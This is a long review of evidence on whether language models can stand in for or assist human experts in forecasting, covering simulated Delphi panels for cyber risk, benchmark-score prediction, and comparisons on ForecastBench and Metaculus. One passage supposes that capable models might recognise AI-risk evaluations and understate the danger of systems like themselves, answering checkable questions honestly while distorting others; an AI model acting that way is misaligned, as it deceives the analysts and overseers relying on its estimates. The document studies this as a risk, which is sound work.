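Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance considered three kinds of estimator: subject experts, skilled general forecasters, and language models playing experts. According to the paper, subject experts have the highest validity but are scarce, and people who know both a field such as cybersecurity and the current state of AI are scarcer still. Several of the paper's objections to simulated experts would apply even if the models forecast well.

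Some participants objected that the method is new and that too little evidence supports it. Simulated experts have produced coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown those estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. Defenders of model panels can reply that nobody has shown this for the human estimates either. In the malware study, the two groups of human experts differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, so at least one group must have missed the true probabilities by an average of 8 points or more.

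In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) give more specific evidence of unreliability. They asked language models for prior distributions, which describe how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before any data come in. A Bayesian statistical model then updates the prior using the data. One test compared the models' distributions with those of six psychology researchers, who had described the typical strength of correlations in their fields. The two sets had little in common. GPT-4's distributions gave more weight to the middle of the scale, while the other models' gave more weight to the two ends. Telling the models to play specialists in different branches of psychology made no noticeable difference.

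In a second test, Selby and colleagues asked models 25 questions about proportions, in subjects from healthcare to marketing. They measured the confidence of each answer by the number of observations that would justify it. Confidence depended more on the model than on the question. One small model, Mistral 7B, occasionally gave answers that would take a thousand or more observations to justify. A third test covered December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities. In many cases the language model's estimate fitted the weather records so badly that a simple statistical model did better after two observations, the fewest it could use. Selby and colleagues concluded that these limitations highlight the "irreplaceable value of human expertise" in statistical modelling.

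One objection is that Selby and colleagues tested old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They also tested them one at a time and without a briefing, while Lorenz and Fritz make their claim for panels that receive evidence. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) got better results from models of a similar age. It used priors from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 in several prediction tasks with few labelled examples. Predictions based on these priors reached a given accuracy with less data than predictions based on an uninformative prior, which favours no value in particular. The gain was large on a private medical dataset about urinary infections, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Because the comparison was with an uninformative prior, it shows that the models knew something relevant, but not that they knew as much as a doctor.

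One of Selby and colleagues' findings does seem to hold for newer models. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap shrank to 0.5 points between personas but was still 4.4 between models. An analyst who writes five expert roles for one model therefore gets much less variety than the number of roles suggests.

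Jackson and colleagues also object that the systems producing the estimates share their basic design with the systems being assessed, a problem they call epistemic circularity. Lorenz and Fritz, for example, had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick estimate the scores of an agent that ran on Llama 4 Maverick. Any error in a model's estimate of its own abilities, or those of its successors, carries over into the estimate of the risk they pose.

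Analysts can partly test for this problem by comparing a model's errors on agents built on that same model with its errors on other agents, and by taking estimates from several developers' models. Using several models helps less if they all learned the same misconception from similar training text. Human experts are not fully independent of AI developers either, because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, they need evaluation results and incident records to form a judgment. The objection is much weaker outside AI risk, where a language model has no special relation to the subject of the forecast, such as an ice sheet.

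A related worry is that more capable models may recognize when someone is evaluating AI and give answers that serve some aim other than accuracy. A model might understate the danger of systems like itself, for example. Questions with known answers offer limited protection, because a model that can tell which answers the analyst can check could answer those honestly and distort the others. Jackson and colleagues present this as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed in risk estimates. Human experts can have interests too. A consultant, for instance, may sell protection against the attacks in question. Using rival developers' models and disguising the purpose of a question should make distortion harder. Still, this is the hardest objection to dismiss, because it grows stronger as models improve, whereas improvement should reduce doubts about accuracy.

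Finally, policymakers may distrust a model's estimate even if it is as accurate as an expert's. Jackson and colleagues write that human judgment carries an institutional legitimacy that automated systems may lack. A regulator can publish the names and qualifications of a panel's members and call them to defend their figures at a hearing. Being open about a model's methods and publishing its errors on questions with known answers could reduce the distrust. But legitimacy also depends on who can be held accountable for a decision, so better forecasts alone would not remove the objection.

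Jackson and colleagues ask for more validation and for methods that combine automated estimates with expert oversight. They do not conclude that analysts should exclude model estimates, since human alternatives are hard to scale up.

### Models as assistants and extra panelists

Experts and models can be combined in several ways. With *AutoElicit*, experts describe what they know in plain language and the model turns it into a probability distribution, so they don't need the statistical training this step usually requires. A model can also advise each expert during the exercise, or give its own estimate for the analyst to average with the panel's.

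In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested models as advisers in November 2023. The participants were recruited online and were not subject experts; 991 remained after exclusions. Each participant forecast six numbers that would become known at the end of December, including a stock index, the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea and the exchange rate of the rouble, and could consult a chatbot throughout. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A second group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

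Schoenegger and colleagues limited the influence of extreme answers, then divided the errors on each question by the control group's standard deviation so that questions measured in dollars and in migrants could be compared. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the deliberately bad one (28% lower). One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had confused many participants, and some may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The true value was very large, so the bad assistant's inflated figures happened to bring people closer to it. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced the error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but the researchers decided on this analysis only after seeing the data.

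For expert elicitation, the combined forecast matters more than the individual ones. On all six questions, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.41 with the bad one. Without the Bitcoin question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28, so the bad assistant went from the lowest error to the highest. On those five questions, it made individuals more accurate on average but their median less accurate. A likely reason is that it pushed many people in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out. An analyst who gives every panelist the same model takes a similar risk, and collecting the experts' own estimates first would limit it.

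The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot, and it did not compare assisted people with the model's own forecasts on the same scale, so it cannot show that the people added anything. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the human contribution may be temporary. They write that in chess, a human partner could make the difference from roughly 1994 to 2004, before programs became much stronger than people.

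Later studies have compared models alone with people and models working together. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, who worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, a betting market, and were settled between November 2025 and January 2026. Forecasts were given Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

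| Forecasters | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|
| 35 people without a model | 14.7 |
| Four models without people | 5.5 |
| 24 people who mostly adopted the model's answer | 10.4 |
| 9 people who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 31.7 |
| 9 people who reasoned back and forth with the model | 3.8 |
| The betting market | 3.5 |

Of the 42 people with access to a model, 33 belonged to groups that did worse on average than the models alone. Those who used the model to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The nine best participants offer some support for combining people with models, but Ming sorted people by working style afterwards, so the study doesn't show that others would improve by copying them. Their lead over the models was also small. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, the two strongest of the four models, each scored 4.6 alone. The participants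 were not experts on the questions, and a specialist might notice mistakes that they missed.

Results from business forecasting also depend on the circumstances. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast covered a short period. In the Kickstarter study, Csaszar and colleagues found that combining the forecasts of the best human investor with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no more accurate than using the model alone. No other pairing of a person and a model showed a gain either. The researchers combined the forecasts only after they had been made, and did not test people and models working together.

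### When averaging helps

Whether an average beats the better of its two sources depends on how large their errors are and how strongly the errors are correlated. The usual measure of size here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Suppose that neither source is biased, that the expert's typical error by this measure is σₑ and the model's is σₘ, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the equal average is

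½ √(σₑ² + σₘ² + 2ρσₑσₘ)

If the expert's error is 10 and the model's is 8, the average of their forecasts has an error of 6.4 when the errors are uncorrelated. Including the less accurate expert still improves the estimate because the two often err in opposite directions. At a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 7.8, barely better than using the model alone. At 0.8, its error is 8.5, worse than using the model alone. The two approaches are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.58.

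An analyst can do better than an equal average by giving the expert a smaller weight. The best weight for the expert is

(σₘ² − ρσₑσₘ) / (σₑ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₑσₘ)

| Correlation of errors | Error of the equal average | Best weight for the expert | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 39% | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 29% | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.5 | 0% | 8.0 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the expert's estimate adds nothing to the model's, even though the expert is only slightly less accurate. One possible explanation for the Kickstarter result is that the best investor was too inaccurate compared with the best model, or made mistakes too similar to the model's, for combining them to help.

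The analyst has to estimate the correlation from questions with known answers to choose the weights, but a typical set of seed questions is too small for a reliable estimate. If the correlation across 20 independent questions is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the true value in the example could lie on either side of the break-even point.

The same arithmetic applies to a panel of only models. If five estimates each have a typical error of 8, their average has a typical error of 3.6 when the errors are uncorrelated, but 7.7 when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. Adding personas to one model does little to lower that correlation if they all share the model's mistakes. Adding a human expert, or a model from another developer, may improve the average more, even if their individual errors are larger.

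### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. The most direct is how accurate experts and models are when they answer the same questions from the same information. Replacing experts with models requires the models' errors to be at most slightly larger than the experts'. Combining their forecasts can work even if one side is clearly less accurate, as long as its mistakes are different enough from the other's.

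The views also differ on whether a small error on a published figure shows that a model can forecast, or only that it can recall or interpolate. They also differ on how accurate models' and experts' uncertainty estimates are. Selby and colleagues' results suggest that a model's confidence may depend more on which model it is than on how much relevant knowledge it has. Human experts also often give ranges that are too narrow, so the comparison has to cover the uncertainty estimates of both.

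The last disagreement is over whether a model's success on questions with known answers carries over to quantities that nobody can observe. People who worry about shared blind spots or strategic answers think that questions with known answers cannot reveal the most important errors.

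## Accuracy of experts and models on the same questions

The accuracy a language model needs to replace an expert forecaster depends partly on the expert's own accuracy. People have a mixed record of forecasting on questions about AI, and specialists have sometimes done worse than generalists.

### How well people forecast AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys specialists and skilled forecasters about future events, asked its expert panel to forecast AI performance on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has scored 33%, more than twice the forecast, on one set of problems, though the question may be resolved using a different figure.

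People made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and produce a virus by inserting DNA into human cells. All the novices had the materials, minimal instructions and internet access. One group could also use several language models available that summer, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

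Before the results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the study would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
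| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' median forecasts, averaged over the two groups of novices, were 29 percentage points too high. The superforecasters' were 6 points too high, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were therefore the least accurate. Perhaps specialists find it hard to imagine how much a beginner doesn't know, but the survey did not test that explanation.

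The differences between the groups are uncertain because the groups were small. When Parry and colleagues compared the superforecasters with all the other experts, neither difference was statistically significant. Still, the three groups came out in the same order in more than 75% of the artificial samples they drew from the data. They also ranked all the forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers, and the top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

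The result is also imprecise. The percentages correspond to about five successes in the internet-only group and four in the other. With four successes among about 77 people, the true success rate could plausibly be from 2 to 13%. The superforecasters' 16% was slightly above that range, and the virologists' 40% was far above it.

The ranking changes if the risk model uses the uplift, the increase in success that comes from access to AI. The virologists' medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters' medians imply that they would double it. The trial found no increase, so the virologists were closer on the relative change. An analyst who had a good estimate of the success rate for unaided novices and needed only a multiplier might have done better to ask the virologists.

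Whether a model should replace experts thus depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose a model had answered 15% for both groups of novices. Its average error would have been 9 points, much smaller than the virologists' 29 but larger than the superforecasters' 6. Two studies of this model could correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether it outperforms people if they used different comparison groups. An analyst should compare the model with the people who would otherwise supply the estimate. If those people would be virologists, a model that is less accurate than superforecasters could still be an improvement, although hiring superforecasters might be a better one.

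### Forecasting the same benchmark scores

Researchers have seldom asked people and models to forecast the same benchmark scores. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) did so on a small scale in *Look Before You Leap*. Their main question was whether a language model could predict a test score from a written description of the test, before anyone had run it. They collected 767 published results on 528 datasets and had a language model write a description of each from the original papers. The description covered the task, the data source, the scoring method, anything that made the task hard, and the instructions given to the AI system under test. It omitted the dataset's name and all the scores.

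For example, GPT-5 used descriptions of two tests to predict that GPT-4o, an older model, would solve 68% of the word puzzles that callers to a radio programme solve live on air and 14% of the programme's harder weekly challenges. The published scores were 65% and 6%.

For the human comparison, six graduate students and a computer science professor, all specialists in machine learning and language processing, each estimated 20 accuracy scores. They could not search for information and were told to spend two or three minutes on each estimate and write a brief reason. GPT-5 received the same 140 descriptions.

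| Forecaster | Mean absolute error (points) | Correlation with the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Seven researchers | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| Average of the 140 true scores | 21.7 | none |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 | 0.69 |

The researchers did slightly better than the baseline, which is a little more impressive than it looks, because the baseline used the average of the true scores, which nobody could have known in advance. GPT-5's error was about 30% smaller than the researchers'. Both errors are large for a risk model. Park and colleagues consider the model's forecasts good enough to tell a test on which a system would score 40 to 50% from one on which it would score about 80%, but not to distinguish 73.2% from 74.0%. Lorenz and Fritz's model panels missed by only 5 or 6 points, but they had access to other agents' results on the same benchmark, which neither GPT-5 nor the researchers had.

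This is evidence that GPT-5 forecasts benchmark scores better than an individual researcher who spends a few minutes on each. It says less about panels. Each description went to only one person, so there were no estimates to average. The formula for the average of two forecasts extends to larger panels. If k unbiased people each have a typical error σ, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

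σ √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k]

Assuming a typical error of 19.6, a panel of five would match GPT-5's 13.6 if the correlation between its members' errors was about 0.35. If the correlation was above 0.48, no panel of such people, however large, could match GPT-5. It might well be that high, since people from one field who read the same short description lack the same information. But a Delphi panel would have more time, more evidence and a chance to correct misunderstandings.

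Only seven people made forecasts, a sample Park and colleagues acknowledge was small, so a single bad forecaster accounts for a seventh of the human answers. GPT-5 may have seen some of the published results in training, although its error was similar (15.0 points) on 79 results from newly released papers. No people made forecasts for those papers, so the size of the researchers' disadvantage on new results is unknown.

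### Choosing between two research ideas

In other studies, forecasters choose which of two outcomes is the real or better one. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes from AI research. Each question describes two competing ideas, such as two methods of getting past a model's safety training, and the forecaster has to say which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

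The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the training data cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. To build their forecasting system, they trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and added a program that looked up and summarized related papers from before the cutoff.

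The comparison with people used 45 difficult pairs on five topics in language processing and 25 researchers, five for each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. They typically spent nine minutes on a pair, and the majority vote of each topic's five researchers counted as the human answer.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
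| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Specially trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts as a group did no better than chance. The 60% figure overstates their accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same pairs on which they reported the score. When the more mathematically complex idea in a pair was the worse one, its complexity often misled the experts but not the system.

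However, the system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs. If the two were equally good and their mistakes were unrelated, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The system was right 77% of the time on the full test set. This is strong evidence that it can predict research results, but the experts did not answer those questions. The system also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas whose results could not have been in any training data.

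Most of the advantage came from the extra training. Without it, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the full test set right, and other leading models of the time did about as well even when they could consult the same papers. An analyst who puts a similar question to an ordinary chatbot is therefore not using the forecaster that beat the experts.

Wen and colleagues describe these untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may be slightly unfair. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the ideas the second time, and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its choice. Random guessing each time would score only 25% under this rule, so 51.9% suggests some consistency. The experts answered each question only once, so they could not lose marks for changing their answers.

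Later work suggests that special training helps. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that cheaper models trained on past comparisons matched or outperformed frontier models.

### Recognizing the real result in neuroscience

The best-known earlier comparison is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). It uses recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each of 200 studies, the forecaster saw the original abstract and a version with changed findings but coherent text, and had to pick the original. Guessing would again be right half the time.

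The researchers used answers from 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, who were right 63.4% of the time. Counting only the fifth of respondents who rated their own expertise highest on each study, accuracy was 66.2%. The language models averaged 81.4%, 18 points above the human average, and every model beat that average, although the models are now old and some were small.

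However, the models' choices were determined differently from the neuroscientists'. Luo and colleagues measured how well a model could predict the wording of each abstract from patterns it had learned from text, and counted the more predictable abstract as its choice. The models may therefore have picked up on awkward wording in the altered abstracts instead of predicting the science. To check, the researchers gave them only the sentences that differed. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models must have used the background and methods as well. Other tests found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts.

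Combining experts' and models' answers may help, because the studies that were hard for people were largely different from those that were hard for models. The correlation between human and model difficulty averaged 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. The 0.15 is not a correlation of errors, though, because the researchers measured difficulty by the share of correct answers for people and by the difference in surprise for models.

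Later studies are broader. *SciPredict* (2026), for instance, compares 15 models with human experts in each subfield on the same questions about natural science experiments.

### Choosing an outcome and estimating a number

A choice test, like a correlation, doesn't penalize a constant bias. Someone who overestimates every score by 30 points can still choose correctly every time.

The reverse can also happen. An accurate estimator may do little better than chance when the two outcomes are close. Suppose the estimator's errors on the two are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s, and the true values differ by D. The chance of choosing correctly is

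Φ(D/(s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s equal to 10 points, the estimator is right 92% of the time when the true values are 20 points apart, and 56% of the time when they are 2 points apart. The estimator's skill is the same in both cases. This is one reason why the neuroscientists' 63.4% does not show that they are better forecasters than the AI researchers who scored 48.9%. The altered abstracts described substantially different findings, whereas rival research ideas may perform almost equally well.

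An analyst cannot turn a choice score into an expected error. Only a study that measures both can show how they are related. For example, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases but underestimated the large effects.

Choice tests are still useful for comparing people with models, because both face the same pairs. A forecaster who cannot tell which of two quite different results is real is unlikely to estimate either well. Choice tests suit an analyst who has to rank threats or decide which of two safeguards works better. A test like the one with the seven researchers is closer to what an analyst needs for estimating the chance of success at one stage of an attack, even though it is much smaller.

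### World events in ForecastBench

Comparisons on world events are larger and more frequent. Most use yes/no questions, and they usually set models against skilled generalists, not subject experts.

ForecastBench, which FRI runs, asks models 500 such questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data series, such as inflation or the number of riots in a country, and the rest come from prediction platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. The general public's median forecast ranked 22nd, behind several models, after ranking second to the superforecasters a year earlier.

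These figures for GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters come from two sets of questions with no overlap. The superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues adjusted the scores for difficulty and linked the two sets through other models that had answered questions from both periods. They acknowledge that the ranking of GPT-4.5 against the superforecasters depends entirely on this extrapolation.

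On questions taken from prediction platforms, the test also gave GPT-4.5 and the other models the platform's current crowd forecast, and several models copied it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with these forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying these accurate forecasts produced a good score, but that score mostly measures the accuracy of the human crowd.

Removing the crowd's forecast from the instructions may not solve this problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people often start forecasting an event years before it is decided, so their probabilities may appear in a model's training data or search results. Comparing the model with the crowd is then circular. Human forecasters can look at the crowd's forecast too, but they usually have an incentive to improve on it. A language model may do well only where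 people have already published forecasts, which matters to an analyst considering replacing experts because few people publish forecasts about the obscure quantities in a risk model.

The October 2025 results are now out of date. At the time, Bastani and colleagues expected models to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, FRI announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity, meaning their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled human forecasters. The writer works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents, but he was sceptical a year earlier and still describes the agents' high places in recent tournaments as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

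In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* went further, stating that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The claim mainly concerns specialized systems, which add research tools and procedures to a language model. The article puts ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. It also reports that about a year earlier FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many questions in a risk model, including the malware question, are conditional.

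### Professional forecasters on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus allows a more direct comparison because professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions there. Metaculus hires the professionals based on their past results.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The models received summaries of relevant news, and all the events happened after their training data ended. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on the main set of 334 questions, with a Brier score of 0.135, but it did significantly worse than professional forecasters, who had answered a subset of the questions.

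Lu also writes that the best models "ostensibly" outperformed the human crowd. That comparison uses crowd scores from two other studies, 0.149 and 0.121. The model's score is better than the first and worse than the second, but neither crowd answered the same questions as the models, so the scores are not comparable.

Since then the gap has nearly disappeared. Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's scores against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

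| Season | Bot team's score | Significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. The summer result is consistent with that date or an earlier one. However, the bots got worse relative to the professionals for much of the first year, so it would be unwise to infer a trend from two or three seasons.

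The summer result also doesn't establish that the two teams are equally good. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from the bots being roughly 6.5 points behind to 6 points ahead. They would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 7 points but fail one with a margin of 5. Still, the bots are probably no longer as far behind as they were in the first half of 2025.

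The score depends heavily on which bots an analyst includes. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals in the same season, about as badly as the best bots had done two years earlier. Individual professionals also kept an advantage that isn't visible in the team scores. Four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places in the combined ranking, down from nine in the spring.

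Metaculus's professionals are more like the wet-lab survey's superforecasters than its virologists. If superforecasters are generally more accurate than specialists, a system that matches the professionals on ordinary questions may already outperform many specialists on them. This inference combines two separate sets of results, though, because the Metaculus comparison doesn't include subject experts and the wet-lab survey covered only people. Specialists should also have the greatest advantage on technical questions that get little news coverage, which are most like the components of a risk model.

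### Business forecasts

In the Kickstarter study, Csaszar and colleagues compared each forecaster's ranking of the thirty projects with the ranking by money eventually raised. The human forecasters' rank correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Several leading models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. Gemini ordered about 79% of pairs of projects correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster and 50% for guessing.

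This is one of the clearest results in favour of models. It doesn't depend on models remembering the outcomes, on published forecasts of the same projects, or on models and experts being briefed differently. Csaszar and colleagues also asked about every pair in both orders, so a model could not gain by favouring the first project.

The study's human benchmark is weaker because the managers had experience evaluating business alternatives but did not specialize in crowdfunding, and only three trained investors took part. The study also did not include superforecasters, who might have done considerably better.

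The number of outcomes is also small. The models compared 435 pairs, but all of them came from the same thirty projects, so one unexpected success affects 29 pairs. If the projects are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.74, and about 0.1 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.45. These intervals overlap, but comparing the correlations directly on the same projects is a more sensitive test, and Csaszar and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant.

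The study also tested only how well forecasters ranked the projects by money raised. The sums differed by orders of magnitude, so a forecaster could rank every project correctly and still misjudge each sum by a factor of ten.

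## Whether models forecast benchmark scores or recall and interpolate them

GPT-5 missed benchmark scores by about 15 points when it had only a written description of each test. Lorenz and Fritz's panels also saw other agents' scores, and they missed by about 5 points. The panels' small errors could reflect good judgment of an agent's abilities, memory of the published score, or interpolation between similar agents whose scores they saw. For a quantity that nobody has measured, memory can't help, and interpolation can help only if someone has measured similar cases.

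### The hidden-score experiment

Lorenz and Fritz call their procedure Scalable Delphi. In a general instruction, they explain the Delphi process to each simulated expert, describe its persona and ask for an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. In a specific instruction, they define the quantity and supply the evidence. The benchmark experiment stopped after the first answers, so it did not test the steps in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

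The five personas were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In each trial, Lorenz and Fritz hid one published result and showed the panel all the other results on that benchmark, with short descriptions of the agents. On Cybench (20 agents) and CyberGym (23 agents), the hidden result was one agent's overall score. On BountyBench, it was one of 30 results, three for each of the ten agents. The panel's estimate was the average of the five answers.

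The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, with the correlation in brackets.

| Estimator | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 (0.97) | 4.5 (0.97) | 5.6 (0.91) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 (0.95) | 4.9 (0.98) | 4.9 (0.93) |
| GLM-5 | 6.3 (0.96) | 4.2 (0.97) | 5.0 (0.94) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 (0.96) | 4.0 (0.98) | 5.8 (0.92) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 (0.94) | 10.8 (0.74) | 6.0 (0.86) |
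| Average of the other agents | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

The panels beat a simple average by a wide margin on this test, but no human experts took it, so it cannot show whether the panels beat people.

Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, were about as accurate as the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Llama 4 Maverick was clearly worse on Cybench. This may be because it was the only one of the five that did not reason at length before answering, but it is also older and weaker than some of the others.

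The high correlations on BountyBench partly reflect differences between the three tasks. The agents found about 3% of the flaws on average but repaired 57.5%, so a forecaster can predict a lot about a result from the task alone. Predicting each task's average for every agent gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71, which is fairly high but well below 0.97.

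### Whether the models remembered the scores

The best protection against contamination, the presence of the answers in a model's training data, is to use results published after those data end. The training data of GPT-5.1 end in September 2024 and those of Claude Opus 4.1 in January 2025, while BountyBench and CyberGym appeared in May and June 2025. If the developers' stated dates are right, neither model can have memorized any of those 53 results. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out after all three benchmarks, so their training data might include the scores, but their forecasts for BountyBench and CyberGym were no better than those of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

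Cybench is less clear-cut because its first results appeared in August 2024. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked the two commercial models to state each agent's Cybench score without seeing any other scores or descriptions. GPT-5.1 missed by 18.9 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4, about three to four times their errors in the main experiment. Lorenz and Fritz take this as evidence that the panels did not rely on memory.

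This recall test gives little evidence about whether GPT-5.1 had memorized the older scores. Eleven of the 20 scores were published after its training data ended, so it could not have recalled them. The other nine all lie between 5 and 17.5%. A model that recalled those nine perfectly and guessed 10% for the eleven newer agents would have missed by 18.3 points on average, almost the same as GPT-5.1. A model that guessed 10% for all 20 would have missed by 19.4. The test does rule out that GPT-5.1 had memorized the whole table, but the publication dates already excluded that. A model may also be able to recognize a score when given the rest of the table, even if it cannot produce the score unprompted.

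A second, more convincing check is to measure the error on only the newer Cybench agents. GPT-5.1's error was 5.3 points on the eleven newer agents, compared with 4.5 on all 20. Predicting the average of the other agents misses these eleven by 20.5 points. Claude Opus 4.1's error rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points on the eight agents that were new to it. Both increases could be due to chance, and we would expect some increase even without contamination, because the newer scores range from 17.5 to 93% and are harder to guess. Memory of published scores can explain at most a small part of the panels' accuracy.

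The panel could also have learned about the results from the agents' descriptions, which Lorenz and Fritz generated automatically from developers' documents and publications about the benchmarks. Many of the Cybench descriptions hint at the result. The one for Claude Opus 4 mentions a "higher success rate" than earlier Claude models, and the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro refers to its "lower success". These phrases don't include the score, but the panel could use them to estimate roughly where it lay. The two highest-scoring agents had no description, so the hints cannot fully explain the panel's performance. Nobody has measured how much they helped. An analyst repeating the experiment could avoid such hints by using descriptions written before anyone had run the benchmark.

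### How much of the accuracy is interpolation

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the experiment without the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, so the panel saw only numbers. On Cybench, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22, and on CyberGym, from 0.92 to −0.40. On BountyBench, the correlation within tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.30.

The negative values do not mean that the panels had the order of the agents backwards. Suppose that n agents have scores adding up to S, and that the hidden score is x. The average of the visible scores is

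(S − x)/(n − 1)

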